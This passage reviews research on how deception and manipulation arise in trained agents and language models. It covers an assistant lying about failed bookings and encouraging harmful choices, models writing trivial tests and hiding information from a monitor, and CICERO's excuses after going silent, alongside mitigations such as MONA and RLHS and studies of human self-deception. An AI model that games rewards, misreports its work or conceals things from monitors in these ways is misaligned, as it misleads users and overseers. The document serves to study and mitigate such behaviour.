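Aitchison and colleagues found that deception can emerge in one player of a game but not in another. In their game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map. A red soldier tries to find and shoot him. A green soldier, the lumberjack, scores only by harvesting trees. Blue and green soldiers can't see which team anyone else is on, and nobody can talk, so players reveal their team only by how they move and shoot.

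The researchers trained agents from scratch in eight separate runs. In four of them, red received a bonus for actions that would mislead an observer about its team:

bonus = −log (probability of the action for red / probability of the action for any player)

The second probability is an average over the teams that the observer thinks red might belong to. If red takes an action that is half as likely from a red soldier as from a player whose team is unknown, the ratio is 0.5 and the bonus, before scaling, is about 0.69. An action typical of red earns a negative bonus. The researchers also calculated the bonus for players who didn't receive it, which gave them a measure of unrewarded deception.

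By this measure, blue stayed honest, since blue soldiers have to recognise each other to cooperate. Green started honest and became more deceptive over time, although nothing rewarded it for this. Red had the most obvious reason to hide but did not learn to deceive without the bonus.

Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pose as a lumberjack, that blue became hostile to anyone who looked like one, and that green then had to stop looking green. They did not test this explanation, and it fits the runs with the bonus better than those without it, in which red didn't learn to pose as anyone.

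Red agents that trained only on the game's ordinary points never learned to deceive, even though deception seems to have raised red's score slightly. With the bonus, red's average score in the game itself rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 is a defeat. Blue players gave the correct team an average probability of 0.62, down from 0.71 and below the 0.66 they could have achieved by just counting the players on each team. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, red had an incentive that it didn't learn to follow, perhaps because its first clumsy attempts at deception didn't raise its score.

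### Thumbs up

Language models learn about many kinds of lies from their training text before anyone rewards them for results, so we have to compare how often they deceived people before and after that reward training.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes further training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated its users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

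In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a poor rating if the assistant mentions it. After training, the model often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on asking for details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

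The lie about the booking is rewarded immediately. A second setting is closer to Branwen's argument because the reward comes later. A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as gambling or neglecting their medication. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training scored whole conversations, so the model's first message got credit for ratings that came after the user had acted. The model learned to leave out the risks. Each omission gained value from what happened a turn later, as message A did for Germany. But the model already gave some bad advice of this kind before training, and the researchers accept that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

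In a third setting, users of a therapy chatbot describe a temptation, such as stealing or drinking. Some give high ratings when the chatbot encourages them to give in, and the others when it gives sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still advising the others properly.

The researchers then replaced the telling background details with an arbitrary one. Users who rewarded encouragement liked red, and the rest liked blue. The model learned to distinguish the groups by colour. In another version, both groups opened their conversations the same way, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of those with the others.

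This is strong evidence that the ratings caused the behaviour, because one training run produced harmful replies for the users who rewarded them and proper ones for most of the rest. It is evidence about manipulation more than deception, since a model can encourage someone to drink without saying anything false. The starting model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but it must have produced some replies that leaned towards harm, because this method finds new behaviour only by sampling from what the model already does.

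Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When GPT-4o-mini was used to remove harmful conversations before training, the model stopped lying about bookings but talked more users out of booking. The error message may have contributed, since it included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets. Still, as long as users give poor ratings when they hear about the error, training will favour any evasion the filter misses.

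Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the trained models. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the scores were the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues found similar effects in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. But all of their users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but this was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead those people about factual questions and computer code.

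### Sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models compete for an audience. Qwen and Llama, two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote pairs of sales pitches from descriptions of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers with different biographies chose between the two pitches, and training made the model more likely to write the winning pitch. A second training method also had the model predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou repeated the experiment with statements by election candidates and social media posts about the news. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

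GPT-4o then checked new texts against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table shows the share it judged misleading or false, before training and after the second method.

| Type of text | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

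The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's news posts. One of Qwen's false posts said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article had reported at least 78. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure is from Llama and the second is from Qwen. Qwen's vote share rose only 2.4 percentage points with that training method.

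These models wrote some falsehoods from the start, and in most cases training made falsehoods moderately more common. It is less clear that this happened because falsehoods helped the models succeed. The success rate of Qwen's sales pitches rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points under the two methods, but the number of misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to between 13 and 15. Success with customers can hardly explain that increase, which is small enough to be partly due to chance.

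The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches still became more common, by an average of 18%, but false campaign statements did not increase on average.

The trained models became more persuasive to real people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56% of the time. But the simulated customers used in training could not look anything up, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing a feature. Repeating the training with customers who can check the product would show whether the falsehoods depend on being rewarded. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might reduce the problem, because real users can check claims.

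### Bidders who were already lying

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let more capable models improve their own strategies. In each of 50 scenarios, two models bid for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what they write. In one scenario, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements.

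After a session, the agent learned how it had done, considered why, and rewrote its own instructions once. The researchers did not change the model itself. Another copy of GPT-4o compared every statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite and in 90% to 98% after it. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose more, from a range of 36% to 64% to a range of 48% to 78%. The agents were already lying before they learned from results, and learning made them lie more often, although Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception.

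Their success rate rose from at most 10% to between 20% and 48%. This increase is hard to interpret. The earlier figures come from a test in which each bidder made one proposal and the client was supposed to name a winner every time. The two bidders' success rates should therefore have added up to 100%, but no bidder in either position won more than 12% of the time.

Honest bidding did better than the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*, suggests. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers told some agents not to lie and to win by being the best option. Under these instructions, Gemini won every contract, although it still made false statements in about 40% of its turns. Strategies developed under instructions to deceive transferred better to nine new scenarios. Qwen won every time with those strategies, compared with 67% of the time with strategies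 developed under the honesty instructions. But the basic instructions in this test explicitly allowed all the agents to misrepresent themselves, which gave the deceptive strategies an advantage.

Many of these lies also seem to have been planned. When agents were not told to be honest or to deceive in the rewrite, the choice recorded in their written reflections was deception in 80% of turns for Gemini and 60% for Qwen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition encourages lying than that a system can deceive without meaning to.

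### Ignoring what the listener does

If a system misleads people because training rewards it for doing so, it should stop when that reward is removed. Designers can remove it with path-specific objectives, which exclude from the training score any gain that comes through a chosen path in the causal diagram.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates the method with an agent that can take a short path or a long one. A person is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent learns to push them into the river and walk through. The path-specific agent learns from a score calculated as if the person always stayed where they were, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It can still take the short path if the person isn't there.

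For Germany, the designers could cut the arrow from its message to France's move. During training, France would leave the border open half the time whatever Germany said, so both messages would be worth

0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40

Germany would then have no reason to prefer message A. It would still attack whenever it found the border open, because the gain from attacking doesn't depend on the message. The method would turn Germany from a player that chooses its messages by payoff into an opportunistic one, and its expected score would fall from 0.44 to 0.40.

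Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets two points for not being attacked and one point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

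With ordinary training, the player learned to defend every time. The opponent attacked only players that retreated, so a weak player got two points by defending and one by retreating. Path-specific training scored the player as if its choice did not affect the opponent's move, and the player learned to retreat when weak. Its average score would fall only from 2.9 to 2.8, because it is rarely weak.

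In the second game, a speaker sees a number and sends a signal to a listener, who has to bet on the number. The speaker usually gains if the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Ordinary training produced a speaker that lied on those occasions. Path-specific training stopped the lies, but it also removed any incentive to tell the truth because no signal could affect the speaker's score. As a result, the speaker learned nothing and the listener could only guess. A Diplomacy player trained this way would have no reason to negotiate.

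Sahbane and colleagues therefore tested a more selective method called shielding, which checks each new strategy in every possible situation and rejects any that deceives the listener under Ward and colleagues' formal definition of deception. The player starts with a strategy known to be honest and adopts a better one only if it passes this check. In both games, the player learned the best honest strategy, which in the second game is to always report the true number.

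Both games last one turn, and the other player's strategy never changes. The check has to cover every possible situation, which may be impossible in a game as large as Diplomacy. Ward and three co-authors also reported in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" that path-specific objectives can reduce deception in language models, so the approach isn't limited to toy games.

### No credit for later steps

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer predicts it will be. This removes Germany's preference for message A in a different way. They tested MONA in three settings where an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

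In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software, which had to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. When trained with MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote much better programs.

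The second setting is closer to deception. A model rewrites a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve it. The data reward decisions that take nationality into account, and a monitor checks for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the rewritten text so that it could use it when deciding. In the third setting, a simple agent moves blocks on a grid in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to obstruct the camera with one block and then collect the reward twice. MONA prevented both behaviours, even though its overseer had no extra information and could not detect them.

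Farquhar and colleagues also let the overseer's approval depend on what happened after each action. The unwanted strategies could then return, even though each action was still rewarded separately. This is good evidence that credit for later results caused them. The overseer's forecasts could work well even when they were noisy.

MONA can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from the systems of early 2025 were too limited to justify that loss, so they did not recommend MONA for them. MONA also can't prevent deception that is rewarded immediately. It would not stop the assistant from lying about a booking, because the user gives the good rating right after the lie. It might help when the assistant leaves out the risks of gambling and is rewarded only after the user has gambled, but Williams and colleagues did not try MONA.

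### Ratings after the consequences

Another remedy is to wait before asking for a rating. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues argue that people who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect, and the adviser can influence that expectation. For example, a shop assistant can earn a good rating by letting a customer believe that a television has a feature it lacks.

Their method shows raters a simulated outcome, such as the television arriving without the feature, before they rate the advice. They tested it with language models that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings could make the models' advice more popular while leaving people worse off. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome produced substantially better advice, including in a study with real people. However, the method requires someone to simulate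 the consequences, and training may still reward harmful advice if the simulation leaves out the harm.

RLHS brings later results into the training, while MONA keeps them out, because they deal with different ways a system can gain reward. RLHS gives the person who was misled a chance to correct the reward, so it should work on the false booking, which the user will discover at the airport. MONA stops the system from collecting a reward that an earlier step has corrupted.

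Hindsight alone would change nothing for Germany if its reward is its share of the final score, because that score already reflects the successful attack. It would help if France rated Germany's message after seeing what Germany did next, and the rating counted towards Germany's reward. A bad rating would then act as a betrayal penalty.

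## How people deceive themselves in order to persuade others

Branwen compared CICERO to a person who sincerely promises not to steal and later gives in, and noted that sincerity makes the promise more convincing. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that this might be why people deceive themselves. He reasoned that if animals often gain by deceiving one another, natural selection will make them better at spotting deception. Deceivers who show that they know the truth will then do worse than those who have also hidden it from themselves.

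*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) developed this suggestion into a full theory. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people who believe their own false claims have several advantages over liars. They don't show the nervousness that can give a liar away, and they avoid the mental effort of keeping track of two versions of events. If the truth comes out, others may also punish them less, because an honest mistake is easier to forgive than a lie. The theory also covers people who overrate themselves, since their unwarranted confidence can win them status and allies.

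The article appeared with commentaries by other researchers, some of them critical. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the theory was powerful but overused. In his view, a false belief counts as self-deception only if the person also has an accurate one somewhere in their mind, and it helps only when someone is trying to detect lies. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubted that these biases exist in order to deceive anyone. He pointed out that people who argue a case look mainly for reasons on their own side, and may end up believing it because those are the reasons they have found. Self-deception would then be a by-product of the way people reason. Mercier's objection is harder to answer than Pinker's because it predicts much of what the experiments found.

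### Speeches about Mark

Trivers and his colleagues published an experiment on his idea forty years later. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) found that people who could earn money by persuading others gathered information in a biased way, convinced themselves, and were then more persuasive.

Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes one of their experiments. The researchers asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark, and offered a bonus for persuasive speeches. Some had to make Mark likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Everyone first watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. Some saw videos that began with Mark recycling and returning a wallet, and ended with him catcalling someone and punching a friend. Others saw the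 bad behaviour first.

Among the people who had to make Mark likable, those who saw the good videos first stopped watching sooner, thought better of him, and gave speeches that other participants found more convincing. The same thing happened in reverse among people who had to make him unlikable.

But these people may not have been deceiving themselves. Someone who has to praise Mark needs good deeds to write about, and can reasonably stop watching once they have seen enough. They will then think well of Mark because they have seen mostly good behaviour, and their speech may be convincing because they have good material for it.

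Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found that participants were more likely to overestimate how well they had done on a test if they expected to have to convince others that they had done well. When these participants could look for feedback on their performance, they searched in ways that brought them more good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

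### Beliefs that people will bet on

People may misreport their beliefs in a survey, so the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele paid people for accurate beliefs in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which shares its title with the 2025 work mentioned earlier. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could win €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had finished in the top two of their group. The other half didn't yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two, under payment rules that made an honest answer the most profitable.

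Since half of each group finishes in the top two, accurate answers would have averaged 50%. The uninformed half averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%. The contestants were thus 12 points too confident, and about a third of this came from having someone to convince. The difference between the two averages was barely statistically significant, and excluding one very pessimistic person from the uninformed half made it insignificant. The difference was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the contestants averaged 60.8% and the uninformed participants 54.4%.

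To test whether confidence persuades interviewers, the researchers gave each contestant a hint about their result that had a one in four chance of being wrong. Some contestants therefore became more or less confident by luck alone. In the interviews, contestants said only one sentence, which gave their estimate of the probability that they had finished in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewers' own estimate of that probability by about 0.32 points. Since the prospect of an interview raised private confidence by 4.2 points, it would improve a contestant's rating by 4.2 × 0.32, or about 1.3 points, which is a small gain from self-deception.

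Most contestants also lied, telling interviewers a higher probability than the one they had given in private. The more confident ones exaggerated less, so self-deception seems to have reduced the lying without eliminating it.

Schwardmann and van der Weele failed to show the whole process in the same people. In the second experiment, contestants who knew about the interviews when they stated their beliefs did no better in the interviews than contestants who learned about them afterwards. But by the end of the interviews, those who learned later had become almost as confident as the others, so there was little difference in confidence to reward.

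Another difficulty is that people in laboratories detect lies only slightly more often than chance. If listeners seldom catch liars, speakers gain little by believing what they say. Schwardmann and van der Weele suspected that spouses and professional recruiters are better at it, so they gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Trivers's theory predicts that contestants' private confidence would affect these interviewers' ratings more, but it didn't seem to affect them at all. The result is hard to interpret, because only 7 of the 48 contestants these interviewers met had received a misleading hint.

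The researchers also found weak evidence that contestants who thought confidence helps in interviews were more likely to become more confident. They found no sign that the motive was to avoid guilt about lying or to appear consistent.

### Fifteen minutes to prepare

Debating competitions are a good place to study persuasion because the organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before they spoke, they privately estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For example, debaters on a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU judged how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than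 advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the probability that teams proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on it.

After those 15 minutes, the two sides already differed by 7.2 percentage points in their beliefs about the facts and by 5.9 points in their confidence that the proposing side would win elsewhere. They did not clearly differ in how they divided money between charities. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not remove the gaps, and much of the difference in factual beliefs remained the next day. The effect on factual beliefs was about half as large for experienced debaters as for the others, but the effect on confidence was the same.

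Random assignment shows that arguing for a side changed what debaters believed, but not that they changed their beliefs in order to persuade. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence, as we would expect if Mercier is right. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side also received slightly higher scores from the judges, but this could easily be chance. Schwardmann and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot distinguish Trivers's explanation from the by-product explanation.

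Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data in several ways. The main results held up, and the gap in factual beliefs was still 6.2 points after they controlled for debaters' initial beliefs. They could not repeat the analysis of the judges' scores, because those scores could have identified individual debaters, so the weak evidence that self-persuasion helps people win debates remains unchecked.

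In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. Some learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others learned afterwards. Those who knew their side beforehand disagreed more about what would be fair and what a judge would decide. In 2019, an independent team, Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner, repeated the experiment with new participants and found the same effect, but only about half as strong.

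The table gives the effects in standard deviations, as Schwardmann and colleagues calculated them. One standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | Negotiate a settlement | 1.09 (fairness), 0.93 (judge's decision) |
| Hippel and Hoeppner | The same | 0.65 (fairness), 0.39 (judge's decision) |
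| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Convince an interviewer | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Convince readers | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Win a debate | 0.26 (facts), 0.23 (confidence), 0.05 (charities) |

A 2020 experiment by Uri Gneezy and colleagues found a larger effect, 1.52, among 900 people who gave financial advice and could earn a commission. This was the largest effect in the review by Schwardmann and colleagues. The average effect among the debaters was about a fifth of the laboratory average. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics, and that journals may have been more likely to publish large effects. People do seem to convince themselves of what they have to argue, but the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments.

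### Persuading and summarising

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to test Trivers's explanation against Mercier's. They planned to pay some people to write messages persuading others to support or oppose a social issue, and others only to summarise the arguments for one side. If people change their beliefs in order to persuade, the persuaders should change theirs more. If dwelling on one side's arguments is enough to change beliefs, both groups should change by about the same amount. The title of Rand and Zhang's 2025 article, "Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception", states a conclusion that favours the by-product explanation.

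This counts most against the experiments in which people prepared a case, such as those with the debaters and the speeches about Mark. The Munich contestants had no case to prepare, since they would only have to say one sentence, and they stated their beliefs soon after learning about the interviews. They could have started rehearsing reasons why they had done well, but their overconfidence is still the best experimental evidence for Trivers's theory.

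### Does self-deception need a deceiver?

Ordinary deception involves one person who knows the truth and another who doesn't. If the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, that person seems to have to believe something and its opposite at the same time. They also have to trick themselves without noticing, although a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), these two paradoxes have led a few philosophers to doubt that self-deception is possible.

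The philosopher Donald Davidson kept the comparison between self-deception and deceiving someone else by arguing that a boundary within a person's mind can separate conflicting beliefs and intentions. In one example from the encyclopedia, a Nazi official recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil, so he sets out to convince himself that he isn't involved. He would have no reason to do this if he didn't recognise the truth.

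Alfred Mele thinks we can explain ordinary cases of self-deception without any intention to deceive oneself. Suppose Allison believes her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of her evidence suggests otherwise. She holds this false belief because she wants it to be true and so misreads the evidence. For Mele, that is nearly enough for self-deception. He later added that Allison must be aware of a significant chance that she is wrong, and must mistakenly think she has reasoned properly. She never has to believe the truth or plan to avoid it.

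Davidson's side of the dispute over self-deception holds that it requires an intention, while Mele's side holds that it is enough for a motive to explain the error. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, call views like Mele's "deflationary" because they reduce self-deception to biased judgement. The dispute resembles the one over whether a program can deceive without aiming to create a false belief.

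The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that motives alone can't explain why self-deception is so selective. People badly want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them, and he argued that an intention would explain which ones. Mele answers that people weigh the consequences of being wrong in each direction. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Josh loves a certain chocolate and would rather not learn that exploited farmers produce it. Wrongly believing that the farmers are well treated would do him little harm, so he demands more evidence to believe that they are exploited than to believe that they aren't.

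If Mele is right, people should deceive themselves less when mistakes have worse consequences. Schwardmann and colleagues tested something close to this by raising the prize for accurate beliefs from €5 to €50 for some questions. With the larger prize, debaters' factual beliefs were no less biased, and their confidence was perhaps slightly less biased. But even then, the bias cost debaters only about €2 per question on average, so this is weak evidence against Mele.

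Trivers's theory doesn't need Davidson's divided mind, because a biased way of handling evidence could spread by making people persuasive, even if nobody intends to be fooled. Trivers's self-deceivers gain from what other people come to believe, whereas Allison isn't trying to convince anyone, and her belief comforts her whether or not she mentions it. The person who promises not to steal is self-deceived in either way only if something other than honest error explains the promise.

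### A promise not to steal

Suppose a friend lends you a key to her flat, where she keeps some cash, and you promise not to take any. Taking it would be worth 100 to you at once, but guilt and the loss of the friendship would later cost you 150. Suppose also that you always count anything in the future at half its value. When you make the promise, both the money and its consequences are in the future:

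0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

You therefore sincerely intend to leave the money alone. A week later you are standing in front of it, and only the consequences are still in the future:

100 − 0.5 × 150 = +25

You now take it, even though you have learned nothing new and didn't lie to your friend. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of reversal in 1955, arguing that people who weigh the future in certain ways will abandon their own best plans. If they realise this, they can commit themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors bind him to the mast, or choose only plans that they will follow.

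In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared "sophisticated" people, who foresee such reversals, with "naive" people, who don't. A sophisticated person would calculate the +25 in advance and could refuse the key or ask the friend to lock the money away. Making the promise anyway, while expecting to steal, would be planned deception, whereas a naive person promises in good faith.

Naive people can make the same mistake repeatedly. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student has to miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, but the student counts future losses at half their value. On the first Saturday, missing that day's film means losing 3, while missing next week's counts as losing only 2.5, so the student puts off the report and sincerely expects to write it next week. The same thing happens on the next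 two Saturdays, when the comparisons are 5 with 4 and 8 with 6.5, and the student ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated student writes the report on the second Saturday, knowing that it would otherwise wait until the fourth.

The naive student wrongly predicts their own behavior twice, on the first and second Saturdays, with no one to persuade. We don't need a theory of self-deception to explain these errors.

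People also overestimate how generous they will be. In research published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students about a coming charity sale of daffodils. 83% said they would buy at least one flower, but only 43% later did. They were more realistic about other students, expecting 56% of them to buy. In another study, people predicted that they would give away an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment, while people who actually faced the choice gave $1.53. When participants learned how others had behaved, they adjusted their predictions about other people but not about themselves.

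The students had evidence against their forecasts and failed to use it, which is part of what self-deception requires. But self-deception also requires that a false forecast persist because it is useful, and the students had little to gain from theirs, though some may have wanted to look kind to the researchers or enjoyed thinking well of themselves. People can ignore a long record of broken promises without gaining anything by it, so such a record is not enough to prove self-deception.

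### Is the forecast there to persuade?

Self-deception of the kind Trivers described differs from misprediction in that the person keeps the false forecast because it persuades others. Researchers could test for this by changing how much the person stands to gain from persuading someone and seeing whether the forecast changes too.

Suppose people who borrow the key steal 30% of the time. One group knows the friend will decide whether to lend it after talking to them. Another group knows a coin toss will decide, so nothing they say can help. Before anyone speaks to the friend, everyone privately estimates how likely they are to steal and earns money for accuracy, as the Munich contestants did.

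If both groups put the risk at 5%, they are wrong by 25 points for reasons unrelated to the conversation ahead. If the coin-toss group says 20% and the other group says 5%, then 10 points of the second group's error are ordinary misprediction, and the other 15 arise because they expect to have to persuade the friend. A single forecast can contain both kinds of error. The Munich contestants' overconfidence was similarly mixed, and only a third of it was due to the upcoming interviews.

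The experiment would also need a third group to address Mercier's objection. Its members would list reasons why someone might trust them with a key, but would gain nothing by doing so. If they also ended up at 5%, listing the reasons would be enough to explain the false forecast.

The persuasion experiments measured beliefs about test results, a stranger and public affairs, but not people's forecasts of their own behavior. Epley and Dunning measured such forecasts, but didn't vary what people could gain by persuading someone. It remains an assumption that people become more optimistic about keeping a promise when they need someone to believe it.

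The test could also miss a long-standing habit of self-deception. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that, on Trivers's theory, people may deceive themselves even when they have no chance to deceive others. Someone who has gained trust all their life by making sincere promises might put the risk at 5% in both groups, even if that past success is why they are so optimistic. To detect this, researchers would have to follow people long enough to see whether the habit fades once it no longer earns them trust.

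Von Hippel and his collaborators followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. According to Scientific American, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but their mental health and athletic performance did not improve. Boys who overrated their intelligence did not become more popular. A social reward like popularity could sustain a false belief for years, though the study did not test whether the boys would have become more realistic without it.

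## Whether AI systems are opportunists or deceive themselves

A program deceives itself in the way Trivers described if it wrongly predicts its own behaviour, has enough evidence to predict it correctly, and keeps making the wrong prediction because it convinces others. Two people debated on LessWrong whether this describes CICERO. One was sceptical that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would catch deception, while the other was optimistic that it would.

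The sceptic argued that deception is behaviour that benefits the agent, and that no part of the agent has to look deceptive. On this view, CICERO expects to be more cooperative than it turns out to be. These false forecasts make it a worse planner, but training keeps them because they make its messages more convincing. They are also simpler to produce than lies, since a liar needs an accurate picture of the world as well as a story, while a sincere agent needs only a few rules of thumb that distort its picture of itself. A researcher who examined the internals of such a system would find that its promises were sincere.

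The optimist doubted that CICERO had any picture of itself to distort. Its language model receives the current plan but no information about a backup plan or a betrayal under consideration. When CICERO asks for help with an attack, it reports its current plan and makes no claim about what it would do if things changed. That would make it at most an honest, short-sighted opportunist. The optimist also expected intended deception to replace the unintended kind, because a system with a better model of itself would foresee its betrayals and hide them on purpose.

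### Why CICERO's forecasts were wrong

The sceptic is right that CICERO mispredicted its own conduct. It could assure France that an army would stay in the Ruhr next year and then attack, because the assurance came from a model that forecast the plans people would state, while a separate planner chose the moves. This would be self-deception only if the forecasts were wrong because wrong forecasts had persuaded people. But Meta trained the forecasting model only to imitate, so convincing France did not make the model more likely to repeat a forecast. Nothing in CICERO's published design suggests that it deceived itself.

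The filter that compares drafts by value could still favour one with a rosy forecast. If "my army isn't going any further" makes France more likely to open its border this turn, that draft scores well. But the filter only selects which message CICERO sends, based on payoff, and doesn't change the forecast behind it.

When CICERO predicted how others would respond, it also assumed that it would act more consistently with its conversations than it did. This assumption is the part of the design closest to the flattering self-image the sceptic described, and Meta adopted it because it seemed useful. But it represents what opponents in anonymous games would expect of CICERO, and it may have represented those expectations accurately. CICERO did not use it to choose its own orders.

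CICERO may have copied the results of self-deception in people. If Diplomacy players sincerely promise more than they will deliver because sincere promises have worked for them, a model that imitates them will overpromise too, but for a different reason. Nobody seems to have tested whether players overpromise in this way. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes CICERO's communication as transactional, with more reliance on strong moves than on building alliances, so even training that rewarded convincing forecasts might have had little to reward.

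The optimist's account also needs correcting. CICERO's value filter estimates how its messages would affect other players in the current turn and screens for those that will help CICERO, though the optimist saw no proof that CICERO considered such effects. The optimist also asked whether CICERO ever made claims about its future conduct. Its intents included orders for the next turn so that it could make such claims.

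We might not want to call these forecasts beliefs. *We need to talk about Cicero* reports one reader's suggestion that a promise to keep Galicia demilitarised may mean only that winning players have tended to use this phrase in similar positions. If so, CICERO had no belief about what it would do and could not have deceived itself. This reading fits the language model better than the system as a whole, because CICERO stored a set of moves for the next turn and wrote messages to match them.

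### Silence followed by an apology

One of CICERO's habits looks more like cunning. Zijlstra, the expert who played six copies of CICERO, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it often stopped writing to players once it had decided to attack or annoy them. He explains that it drafted honest messages about its plans but rejected them all because sending them would have hurt its position.

The published value filter drops only three of eight drafts, so it could not have silenced CICERO by itself. The other filters may have removed the rest. According to a passage from the *Science* paper quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero*, hostile plans sometimes gave the language model unfamiliar material because people rarely announce such plans honestly. Drafts based on those plans may have been unusually poor. Either way, CICERO could fall silent because of its plans, even though the scheduler that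 timed its messages had no information about them.

If CICERO was still working with the player, it quite often began the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, which left CICERO in a much better position.

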